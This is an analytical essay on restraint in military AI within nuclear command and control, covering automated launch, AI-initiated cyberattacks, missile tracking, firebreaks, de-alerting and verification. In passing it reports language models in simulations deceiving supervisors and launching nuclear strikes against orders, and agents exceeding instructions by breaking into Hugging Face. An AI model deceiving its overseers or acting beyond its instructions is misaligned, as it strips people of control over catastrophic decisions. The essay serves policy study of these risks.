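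A later government may also abandon the policy. Bush took nuclear cruise missiles off American ships in 1991 but kept some of their warheads in storage because civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on it. The Obama administration decided to retire the weapons in 2010. President Trump's first administration proposed a new version in 2018, and Congress later funded it over the Biden administration's opposition. Russia announced in 2023 that it had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, from which it had withdrawn them in 1992.

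A treaty does not fully solve this, since governments also leave treaties. Destroying equipment offers some protection because rebuilding takes time and money. Software is easier to restore, so a policy of leaving it unused would probably be easier for a new leader to reverse.

Allies may doubt that a state practising restraint will still defend them. In 2009 a bipartisan US commission reported that some Asian allies would be concerned if Washington retired its nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missiles. But allies can also want restraint. Opposition to nuclear weapons in Germany and South Korea was one reason for Bush's 1991 initiative. Washington can consult allies first and choose limits that leave their defence intact, although this narrows what it can give up.

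The most serious objection is that a rival will exploit restraint, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. Osgood's answer was to risk little at each step. That would limit the damage, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the rival will always cheat.

Self-protection is a better reason to hold back first in some cases. The United States did not revive its biological weapons despite large-scale Soviet cheating, because it still had little use for them. The same reasoning applies to AI that makes a nuclear force more prone to error. If software makes officers more likely to mistake a harmless signal for an attack, the state using it gains by removing it, even if its rival keeps using something similar.

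This argument does not cover every destabilising capability. Software that finds an enemy's missiles may work well and put its operators in no danger. A state that gave it up would lose a real military advantage, and would gain mainly if its rival noticed and became less inclined to strike first. The state would therefore still need a way to show its rival that it had held back.

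## Which military AI capabilities a state could give up

A government that wants to hold back has to decide what to hold back from, and "military AI" is too broad to be an answer. Proposals keep returning to six capabilities, which range from machines that launch nuclear weapons to software that searches for hidden missiles. Four questions help to tell the promising candidates from the hopeless ones:

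1. Does the capability add to crisis instability? Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that analysts should judge the risks of AI within a country's whole nuclear posture. The same warning software is far more dangerous in a state that launches on warning than in one that waits for warheads to land.
2. Can the state separate it from uses it will keep? Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the US State Department, left open whether rules should cover AI technologies or the ways states use them. Since one model can do many jobs, a rule about uses is usually the only realistic choice.
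3. Could a rival notice a breach? Invisible restraint may still protect the state that practises it, but it reassures nobody else.
4. What does forgoing it cost? A cheap limit is easier to adopt, though it is also weaker evidence of peaceful intent.

The answers below are judgements, and several depend on the country.

| Capability | Adds to crisis instability? | Separable from uses the state will keep? | Could a rival notice a breach? | Cost of forgoing it |
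|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated launch | Yes, severely if it acts on a warning | Yes | Probably not before a launch | Low for a state whose forces can survive an attack |
| AI-initiated cyberattack on a rival's NC3 | Yes | Partly: the same tools serve defence, spying and attacks that people order | It might find the intrusion, but not who or what began it | Low to moderate |
| AI-aided tracking of mobile missiles and missile submarines | Yes, if it works or the rival thinks it does | Hardly at all | Not in software; sometimes in ships and aircraft | High |
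| AI warning combined with launch on warning | Yes | Yes: the state can drop either half | Not in software or war plans; often in physical alert measures | Possible loss of land-based missiles in a real attack |
| Uncrewed nuclear delivery systems | Somewhat, mostly through accidents and lost contact | Yes, given an agreed definition | Often, from tests, ports and carrier vessels | Low for the US and China, higher for Russia |
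| Language models that recommend nuclear options | Probably, but the evidence comes from simulations | With difficulty | No | Loss of possible help to a leader with minutes to decide |

### Automated launch and uncrewed weapons

Autocrats may be the leaders least willing to hand the launch decision to a machine. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, China's "Chairman Responsibility System" allows only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, to order a nuclear launch.

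Governments have disavowed automated launch but have not formally renounced it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The report lists the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new as one general obstacle to agreements on emerging technologies. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack would give up little by renouncing automated launch. But a rival would struggle to detect a breach, because software that recommends a launch to an officer can look the same from outside as software that orders one.

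The term "uncrewed delivery system" needs a definition, since every ballistic missile flies without a crew. In proposals, it generally means a vehicle that can travel or patrol for hours or days with a nuclear weapon aboard. The main example is Russia's Poseidon drone, which Putin unveiled in 2018. In October 2025 he said Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

Russia's Poseidon underwater drone is poorly suited to a first strike. Even at 100 knots, near the top of public estimates, it would need more than a day to cross 5,000 kilometres of ocean, too long to destroy missiles in their silos before they could be launched. Russia presents it as a way to retaliate despite American missile defences, and a state that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. The danger is that a drone deep underwater might never receive a radioed order to stop, and that a breakdown near a rival's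 coast could look like an attack.

Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, suggests banning nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other countries about a worldwide ban, and eventually discuss a treaty. Neither country has announced such a platform, so the first step would require little of them. General Robin Rand, then commander of the US bomber force, told Congress in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear role. But the first step would leave out Russia and North Korea, which says it has tested a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

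### Cyberattacks that no person ordered

The most specific recent proposals appeared in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which the American think tank Brookings published in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote from the US side, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote from the Chinese side. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

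Sisson proposes that only humans be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, reports her reasoning that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an order. OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions two months earlier, when they broke into Hugging Face.

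Jiang's list is longer:

- red lines that bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems;
- protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care;
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use identical words to justify different levels of autonomy;
- a military hotline for AI incidents, because one side's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other side might retaliate before it understood what had happened.

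Sisson and Jiang agree that no machine should start an attack on nuclear command, but they want different kinds of rules. Sisson's rule would still let a person order the same attack. Jiang names acts that AI must not commit and targets that deserve protection, some of them far removed from nuclear weapons. He also puts more weight on defining terms.

Clear definitions matter in practice. Suppose a commander tells software to disable an air-defence network, and the software does so by disrupting a relay that also carries nuclear orders. The commander initiated an operation, but whether a human initiated an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) depends on the definition, as does whether the software acted autonomously.

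This approach already had some support at Tsinghua. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao recommends Sisson's earlier idea of a "hierarchy of risks" as a starting point for dialogue, along with security red lines that both countries recognise. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

Requiring a person to start such a cyberattack would probably sacrifice little military advantage, because intrusions into well-defended military networks usually take long preparation and a few minutes for approval would seldom matter. Automated defence is a harder case, because defenders may have only seconds to respond, and a response that reaches into the attacker's network can itself look like an attack. A rival could see an intrusion but not whether a person had authorised it, so the better reason for a state to adopt the rule is to keep its own software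 from starting a nuclear crisis.

### Pledges not to interfere with nuclear command

A broader promise would also cover attacks that people order. In his May 2026 brief, Jiang proposed that Washington and Beijing explore commitments not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3, whether by hacking or by data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system learns from or relies on). The two sides would also look for ways to identify and avoid equipment that serves both civilian and military users, or both nuclear and conventional forces. A 2021 joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies had examined cyber threats to NC3, but Jiang says official policy between the two countries did not take up its points.

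US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control treaties, including New START, which expired in February 2026, are a partial precedent. They barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other means the other used to check compliance. A pledge on NC3 would differ in that it would protect networks whose layout each government keeps secret, rather than a known set of systems that both sides needed for a treaty to work.

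Armed forces also have plans for such attacks. Jiang describes a long-running American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable enemy missiles before launch, partly by cutting off their command systems. To honour a full no-interference pledge, the United States would have to exempt Chinese nuclear missiles from that strategy and work out which command systems controlled only conventional ones.

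Shared networks make a promise not to attack nuclear command systems harder to keep each year. The Arms Control Association warns of the Pentagon's plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, and Fujimoto and Benz report that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for joint command. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British Foreign Office, finds that command functions increasingly rely on cloud services, satellites and undersea cables that defence ministries do not directly control. An attacker trying to keep its promise might not know which commercial link carried nuclear traffic, and the defender would be unlikely to want to publish a list.

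The record of cyber promises is not encouraging either. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but the decline had begun the year before, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Even without a pledge, a state can usefully move its own nuclear communications off shared networks, so that a rival could attack conventional command without hitting nuclear command by mistake.

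### Firebreaks and one-way links

Some proposals would restrict which systems AI can act on rather than its capabilities. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might prevent a planning tool from sending anything to a nuclear unit, or stop automated cyber responses as soon as they reached a protected network. Nuclear forces already have comparable devices. Since the 1960s, coded locks on American weapons have kept crews from arming them without the right code, whatever messages they receive.

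*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) calls a related principle "containment", which means limiting how much of a force any one compromised node can reach and avoiding a weakness common to every node. Torges expects commanders to accept such measures because they protect the commander's own control, while checks on a commander's orders meet more resistance. By this reasoning, a firebreak against rogue software should be among the easier limits for a government to adopt.

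Firebreaks, or pauses that interrupt automated escalation, are harder to arrange between rivals. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging, a Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same time, but nobody has that power over two opposing armed forces. A state that froze its own cyber defences in a crisis would have to trust that its rival had done the same.

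A one-way data link is a stricter form of separation. It has an optical transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. American nuclear power plants use these links to pass readings from protected systems to office networks without letting commands in.

A sensible design would send radar and satellite data to an analytical AI through one-way links and keep the launch system on a separate network with no input from the AI. A hacked or faulty model could then neither alter the raw sensor data nor send a launch order, and officers could check its conclusions against that data. A one-way link from the AI to the launch system would not provide this protection, because the model could send a launch order through it.

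Physical separation can fail. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges in a plant that was not connected to the internet. Maintenance equipment and software updates can carry malware into a separated system, and they also repeat the advice of many cybersecurity experts to assume that an intruder has already got in. A rival also cannot easily confirm that the wiring is as promised.

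### Advice from language models

Firebreaks and one-way links cannot stop a person from carrying a bad recommendation from one network to another. For example, an officer could read the AI's assessment on one screen and type an order based on it on another.

Critics would keep language models out of nuclear advice altogether. The Arms Control Association quotes experts who consider them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for such work. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which language models in simulations deceived their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes against orders, and more capable reasoning did not eliminate this behavior.

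New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes the opposing case. It compares AI with the help a president has today in the few minutes after a warning. An AI tool might estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several alternatives more carefully than anyone could in that time. The resulting decision might still be worse than one made over days with a large staff, but the president would not have that option.

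People may also resist advice from machines. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. This slightly reduces the concern that staff will trust machines blindly, but an exercise from the early 2020s is poor evidence of how they will behave after years of daily use.

A narrower limit would keep much of the benefit. Models could calculate fallout or check a plan for errors, while staff wrote and ranked the options and showed the leader the original evidence they relied on. But summarising intelligence is among the most useful things a language model does, and a summary can influence a leader almost as much as a recommendation. Rivals would not see any of this, so a government would have to want the limit for its own safety.

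### Lower alert levels

A state can also change how it responds to an alarm without changing its software. In the earlier warning example, only 99 of 1,099 alarms were real. A state that waits for warheads to land before launching its own missiles does not have to identify those 99 within minutes, because it will know within about half an hour whether an alarm was false. No improvement in AI could do as much. However, in the 99 real attacks, the state might lose missiles that it could have launched.

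The risk of giving up such a capability depends on the state's nuclear forces. Submarines carry more than half of America's deployed strategic warheads, and the submarines at sea would probably survive an attack. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review accordingly said that the United States does not rely on launching under attack, although it kept the option. A country with few submarines and vulnerable land-based missiles would take a larger risk.

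Kimball urges states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless the other side does so first, could simplify NC3 and relieve time pressure. But a government that makes this promise can still launch on warning, on the ground that the attacker has already fired. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning, and Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* finds that this gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI to process warning data.

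Lowering alert levels, or "de-alerting", means adding physical steps before a launch. Crews might store warheads away from their missiles or remove a part that takes hours to replace. In 1991 the first President Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Gorbachev responded by standing down Soviet bombers and about 500 missiles. Britain announced in 1998 that the missiles on its patrolling submarine would normally need several days' notice to fire.

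The standard objection to de-alerting is that both sides could race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. If each side needs three days to reattach its warheads and one starts 12 hours early, it will have ready missiles for half a day while the other's land-based force cannot respond. Each side would therefore have a reason to start at the first sign of trouble. The head start matters much less if the slower side has enough submarines at sea to retaliate. De-alerting therefore suits land-based missiles in countries with a secure submarine force, but is risky for a state that relies on those missiles to retaliate.

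Physical steps leave at least some evidence. Moving hundreds of warheads out of storage takes trucks, guards and time, and satellites may well detect the activity. By contrast, when the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other, neither could check that the other had complied, and crews could restore the targets within minutes.

### Tracking hidden missiles and submarines

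Finding a rival's retaliatory forces undermines crisis stability more than almost anything else AI might help with, and it is also the capability armed forces would find hardest to give up. It is uncertain how well it would work at sea. Former American officials discussed on ChinaTalk whether future AI could make the oceans transparent, and the Jamestown Foundation reports significant disagreement among Chinese experts over how well remote sensing can detect submarines.

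AI helps against mobile missiles mainly by being fast. A launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After an hour, the radius is 30 kilometres and the area about 2,830 square kilometres. Software that spots a launcher in new images and passes on its position at once keeps the search area small.

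A commander needs the speed of missile-tracking AI in a conventional war too. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the conventional version threatens American bases and aircraft carriers. The US Air Force would want to destroy it on the first day of a war over Taiwan, and missile defenders would want to know where it was so that they could predict a launch. No model could find conventional DF-26s and reliably ignore nuclear ones, since the launchers look alike. A state that promised not to develop missile-tracking AI would therefore give up a capability it needs in a conventional war, and a rival could not check whether it had kept the promise.

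Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable were less worried, agreeing that there were viable ways to reduce the risks of AI-enabled surveillance without sacrificing its usefulness. This may be true of the risks from mistakes, which better testing and human review can reduce, but a rival has most reason to fear tracking that works perfectly.

A state could avoid some of these problems by limiting where or how it uses its sensors. Its navy might keep anti-submarine ships and aircraft out of waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol, or its air force might keep surveillance drones away from known missile garrisons. Rivals can see ships and aircraft, and the state can still use its software elsewhere.

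In arms talks in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union proposed zones in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines, but the United States did not agree. The US Navy was planning at the time to threaten Soviet submarines in their home waters during a conventional war, partly to tie down the Soviet ships defending them. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that such operations might lead Moscow to think NATO was trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent.

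A protected zone also tells an enemy where to look. During the Second World War Bernard Koopman, an American mathematician, worked out a simple formula for a random search:

P(find) = 1 − e^(−C/A),

where C is the area the searchers can cover and A is the area in which the target may be. If 50 ships and aircraft each sweep 400 square kilometres an hour for a day, C is 480,000 square kilometres. A submarine somewhere in 3 million square kilometres of sea then has about a 15% chance of being found. In a zone a tenth of that size, the chance is about 80%. These figures are invented and leave out ocean conditions, coastal defences and the submarine's own efforts to hide. They show why an admiral might refuse a sanctuary that the enemy could enter on the first day of a war.

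For China, the obvious zone would be part of the South China Sea, but that sea carries heavy merchant traffic and several countries dispute China's claims there. The United States would be unlikely to stay out of it, and attack submarines might shelter there alongside missile submarines.

An unannounced limit may be more realistic. In a crisis, a president could order American forces to stop trailing Chinese missile submarines and to keep drones away from nuclear garrisons. China might notice the absence of drones, but not the departure of a submarine that had been following silently. These orders would work better than a ban because commanders could carry them out. They would be most useful before fighting began and hard to maintain once Chinese missiles were hitting American bases.

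### The argument over damage limitation

Some strategists object to giving up this capability because it serves *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight. A rival's decision or an accident could start a war despite everything a government does to avoid it, and every missile destroyed on the ground could then save hundreds of thousands of lives. On this view, a government that had given up the means to destroy those missiles would have failed in its most basic duty.

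Matthew Kroenig argued in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that a state which would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a confrontation, giving it more influence over rivals and making its promises to allies more believable. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. If these arguments are right, a state that refused to use AI to make an enemy's nuclear forces easier to destroy might give up a real advantage.

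The main reply is that the rival will react. If a strike destroys 90% of the earlier force of 50 mobile missiles, and harm is proportional to the number that arrive, the harm falls to a tenth. The capability would then save lives on average unless it made war at least ten times as likely. But if the rival has adopted launch on warning and fires half its missiles before the strike lands, those 25 escape and about 2.5 of the others survive. The harm is then 55% of what it would have been without the strike, and the capability increases expected deaths if it makes war more than about 1.8 times as likely.

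In general, damage limitation saves lives at home only if

q₁ × H₁ < q₀ × H₀,

where q is the probability of war, H is the harm if it happens, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the capability. Supporters concentrate on the fall in H and critics on the rise in q. Nobody can measure either q, which is why the dispute has lasted since the 1960s. The rival can also push H₁ back up by building more missiles, and the formula ignores deaths in the rival's country, which might be enormous.

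In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter concluded that the United States should not seek a significant damage-limitation capability against China, because it would add little to deterrence while increasing the pressure to escalate. China had far fewer warheads then than the 600 or more it has now, and this growth has made a disarming strike even harder.

The case for damage limitation is strongest against North Korea, because its arsenal is small and its leaders may fear a disarming strike whatever capabilities Washington gives up. Russia's force is so large and varied that even excellent tracking would leave it enough weapons to destroy American society, so the gain in H would be small and the added fear would remain. China's case falls between the two and is becoming more like Russia's. Software built to find North Korean launchers can also search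 for Chinese ones, which complicates policy.

### What states have actually given up

There is no public record of a nuclear-armed state abandoning any of these six capabilities as an act of restraint. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but that statement describes an existing practice and does not give up a capability. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the United States has not gone far with AI in nuclear operations because the Pentagon focuses more on AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon also continues to bring AI into the cybersecurity of NC3.

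The nearest precedents, which predate modern AI, include the Soviet rejection of a version of Perimeter without human officers and the stand-down of bombers and missiles in 1991. In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have flown thousands of kilometres without a crew and spread radioactive material along the way. Officials worried that it was too provocative, and ballistic missiles could already perform the same mission. In each case, the government could still retaliate with other nuclear forces.

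## Transparency and accountability: showing others what a state does

States cannot see most of the limits their rivals place on military AI. A state that keeps AI out of its launch systems has to tell its rival, and the rival has to decide whether to believe it. Governments have agreed on very little about what they should tell each other, or about who within a state should be accountable for its military AI. Kimball points out that the principle of human control still has no agreed accountability mechanisms, and that nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained discussions on how each plans to apply it.

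### Four things a state can disclose

Calls for "more transparency" often run together four kinds of disclosure that carry very different risks.

| What the state discloses | What a rival learns | What a rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: where the state bars AI | The state's declared intentions, and a standard for judging its later conduct | Little, though it may learn which decisions will be slow |
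| Process: how the state tests and approves systems | Whether anyone looks for dangerous faults, and who can stop a system | The kinds of error that the tests leave out |
| Incidents: what went wrong | How the system fails, and whether the state admits it | A fault it might trigger again, and material for propaganda |
| Technical detail: models, data, sensors and decision rules | How the system would probably behave in a crisis | Ways to deceive or disable it |

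Policy statements are the least risky form of transparency because a rival can do little harm with them, but they are also hard to check. Examples include the promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear use and China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, describes that pledge as "the most practical measure of transparency."

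A state could disclose its testing process by announcing, for example, that no warning software enters service until crews have used it in exercises with planted false alarms and an official outside the nuclear command has approved it in writing. A rival would learn that someone checks for dangerous faults, but not what the checks found. This kind of disclosure may be easier for AI than for most military technology. According to Perry World House, AI's commercial origins mean that some of the relevant standards and testing practices are already public, so an agreement could refer to those instead of to classified programmes. Process statements can also contain little information. In the Chinese white paper, Beijing claims that strict laws and reliable technical means prevent any unauthorised or accidental launch, but gives no details of either.

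Disclosing incidents is more useful to a rival but more embarrassing for the state. After the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report on the warning system. They counted 147 occasions in 18 months on which officers had conferred about a possible threat. Congress's auditors followed in 1981 with a study of what had gone wrong. A Soviet reader could learn from these reports that ambiguous signals were common and that American officers had caught every one. But Moscow had first reacted with alarm, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter after the 1979 incident to complain of the danger. Washington rejected his account of it. Disclosing an accident can frighten a rival before reassuring it, although a rival that discovers a hidden accident has more reason to worry.

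Publishing technical detail could help an attacker. Suppose a state's warning software discounts any attack of fewer than ten missiles, on the assumption that a real attacker would fire more. The rule resembles Petrov's reasoning in 1983 and might stop a false alarm from starting a war. If the state published it, an attacker could open by firing nine missiles at the command system. But a rival would need technical detail to check the other claims.

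### Monitoring and spying

Political scientists have studied the conflict between transparency and security mainly in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both would gain, because the inspections needed to verify a deal can themselves be dangerous. Fear of cheating does not by itself explain why deals are rare, since a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the monitoring state an advantage that it would rather use than keep the deal.

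In their model, with the discounting of future gains left out, a state keeps a promise not to arm if

[s + (1 − s) × d] × V ≥ s × G − k.

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is the total benefit of the deal, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The bracketed term is the chance that the rival discovers the cheating, because in the model new arms become obvious once a state has them.

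Suppose s is 0.1, V is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The right side is then 9, and the deal holds only if the rival has at least a 39% chance of detecting an attempt. If its satellites and spies give it only a 10% chance, the deal fails. Inspections that raise the chance to 50% would make the deal hold, provided the inspectors learned nothing else.

Now suppose the inspectors also learn something that would increase their own government's gain from a conflict by x. That government will expect at least x from the deal in return for leaving its rival alone, so only 20 − x remains to reward compliance. At 50% detection, the deal holds only if x is no more than about 3.6. At 80%, it can hold with x as high as about 9, but inspections that thorough will probably also raise x. If they were worth 12 to a future attacker and weaker ones were worth 5, neither would produce a deal.

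Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections could never reassure other governments that his weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The powers did limit battleships, because spies could monitor their construction. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited arms that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections only in the rare cases when they expected these to reveal little else.

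How much monitoring is enough is partly a political question. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects the same problem with AI, and expects it to be self-reinforcing. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand more access.

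### The opacity trap

Secrecy also keeps a government from knowing how much time it has before rivals catch up. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil asks why states usually negotiate over technologies that someone already has and seldom over future ones. A state that leads in a new technology keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leader learns that others are close behind, the technology is already emerging or in service, and the leader is caught in a competition it cannot win. Canfil's 2026 article "The Opacity Trap" also examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies.

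A simple calculation, which is not Canfil's model, shows why a leading state might put off agreeing to a limit. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 100 to that state, a limit that binds both sides is worth 40, and a race that ends level is worth 10. If p is the chance that the lead will last, racing is worth 100p + 10(1 − p), which exceeds 40 whenever p is above one third. A leader that cannot see its rival's progress may go on believing that p is 60%, and so keep racing, until the rival has caught up.

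Canfil concludes that early limits attract only unusually far-sighted states with reason to think their lead will be short. He supports this with data on agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. The trap seems to fit AI in nuclear command, where neither Washington nor Beijing tells the other much about what it has installed. But it applies least to statements of policy and process, because a state can say which decisions it will never automate, and how it will test the software that supports the rest, without revealing how advanced its technology is.

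### China's objection

Chinese officials and commentators have long argued that openness burdens the weaker side. According to a 2012 commentary in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, a strong country deters others by displaying its forces, while a weaker one becomes more vulnerable by exposing its limited resources. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, told a Russian newspaper that China's nuclear strategy required some ambiguity about numbers, as Kinling Lo reported in the South China Morning Post.

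Countries with small nuclear forces have some reason to fear transparency. If leaked information lets an attacker destroy ten mobile launchers, a country with 20 loses half its force, while a country with 200 loses a twentieth. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues, in a paper for the Deep Cuts arms-control project, agree that a weaker country has nothing to gain from revealing its weaknesses, and that publishing the locations of mobile launchers or submarines would undermine a second-strike force. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects countries with relatively small forces, such as those in South Asia, to find it harder to combine monitoring with security.

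China's white paper treats nuclear transparency as voluntary and gives most weight to openness about intentions and policies. Rust (2025) explains in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that Beijing has seen most risk-reduction measures as a danger to its second-strike force. He doubts that a sudden end to Chinese secrecy would be good news, because China might also be moving away from a defensive posture.

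The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang judged the risk of inadvertent escalation extremely low, but he still sees value in dialogue and openness. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he argues that regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation helped the Cold War superpowers build confidence and avoid miscalculation, and that Beijing should learn from them. In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), he describes China's traditional secrecy as the approach of a weaker party and argues that it faces new challenges as the country's arsenal grows. Rust reads Wu as thinking that China might be more willing to discuss risk reduction if it were more confident in its second-strike force.

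In Australia, The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?* called the white paper a missed opportunity because explaining China's plans would have reassured the region.

China's objection is persuasive for launchers, submarines and sensors, but much weaker for a statement of which uses of AI China bars. The white paper already lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. If Beijing added that no software may pass a launch recommendation directly to a missile unit, an attacker would learn nothing about where to aim.

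Some Americans fear the opposite imbalance. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that Beijing favours international controls on AI because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make democracies comply. That argument concerns binding rules rather than voluntary disclosure, but the two sides do differ in openness. Wehsener and colleagues describe the American nuclear command system as the best understood of any, because so much about it is public. If Washington alone disclosed more, it would widen a gap in knowledge that already favours its rivals.

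### Why software promises resist inspection

Missile inspectors can rely on physical measurements that have no equivalent for AI. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who give this example, add that researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. They say the researchers' methods do not yet give evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

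Even perfect tests would not solve the problem, because a state could keep a different version of the software elsewhere or install an update the day after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also need to enter some of a government's most secret sites.

China and the United States might not agree on what to inspect. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, and directing forces. A shared promise about "AI in NC3" could therefore cover different things in each country.

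*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that this kind of trouble can be predicted in part by how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely both kinds of use depend on it. Daley summarises the paper's contrast between missile silos, which are large, fixed and obviously military, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of commercial secrets. Military AI resembles the fermenter because the same language model can summarise intelligence for a nuclear command and answer letters for a bank.

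New monitoring technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), also by Vaynman, assesses new technologies by how they affect outside monitoring, concealment, and a state's ability to show that it controls what inspectors learn. AI can improve outside monitoring by searching satellite images for trucks and missile launchers. But satellites cannot detect software, which is easy to conceal, and a state cannot take back what inspectors learn from studying a warning algorithm.

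Large data centres are easier to see, so Daley examines a possible US–Chinese agreement to declare the biggest training runs, in which developers build new models. The agreement might give early warning of a powerful new system, but it would not show whether a missile-warning centre was already using an older, smaller model.

### The 1994 detargeting pledge

Washington and Moscow have already made an unverifiable promise about data inside a nuclear system. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. For missiles that needed a target, American crews entered a point in the open ocean. Russian crews switched theirs to a setting with no flight plan.

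Bruce Blair, a former US missile-launch officer who became a leading specialist on nuclear command, warned that crews could quickly reverse the change and that a Russian missile launched by accident might revert to its old target by itself. Clinton nevertheless repeatedly told American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children, although he could not have known this.

The pledge provided almost no evidence of peaceful intent, because a government planning an attack could also have made it and then changed the targets just before launch. It was more useful as a precaution, because an American missile launched by mistake would probably land in the sea. The Obama administration kept the practice in 2010 for that reason. This benefit did not depend on Russia doing the same or on anyone being able to inspect.

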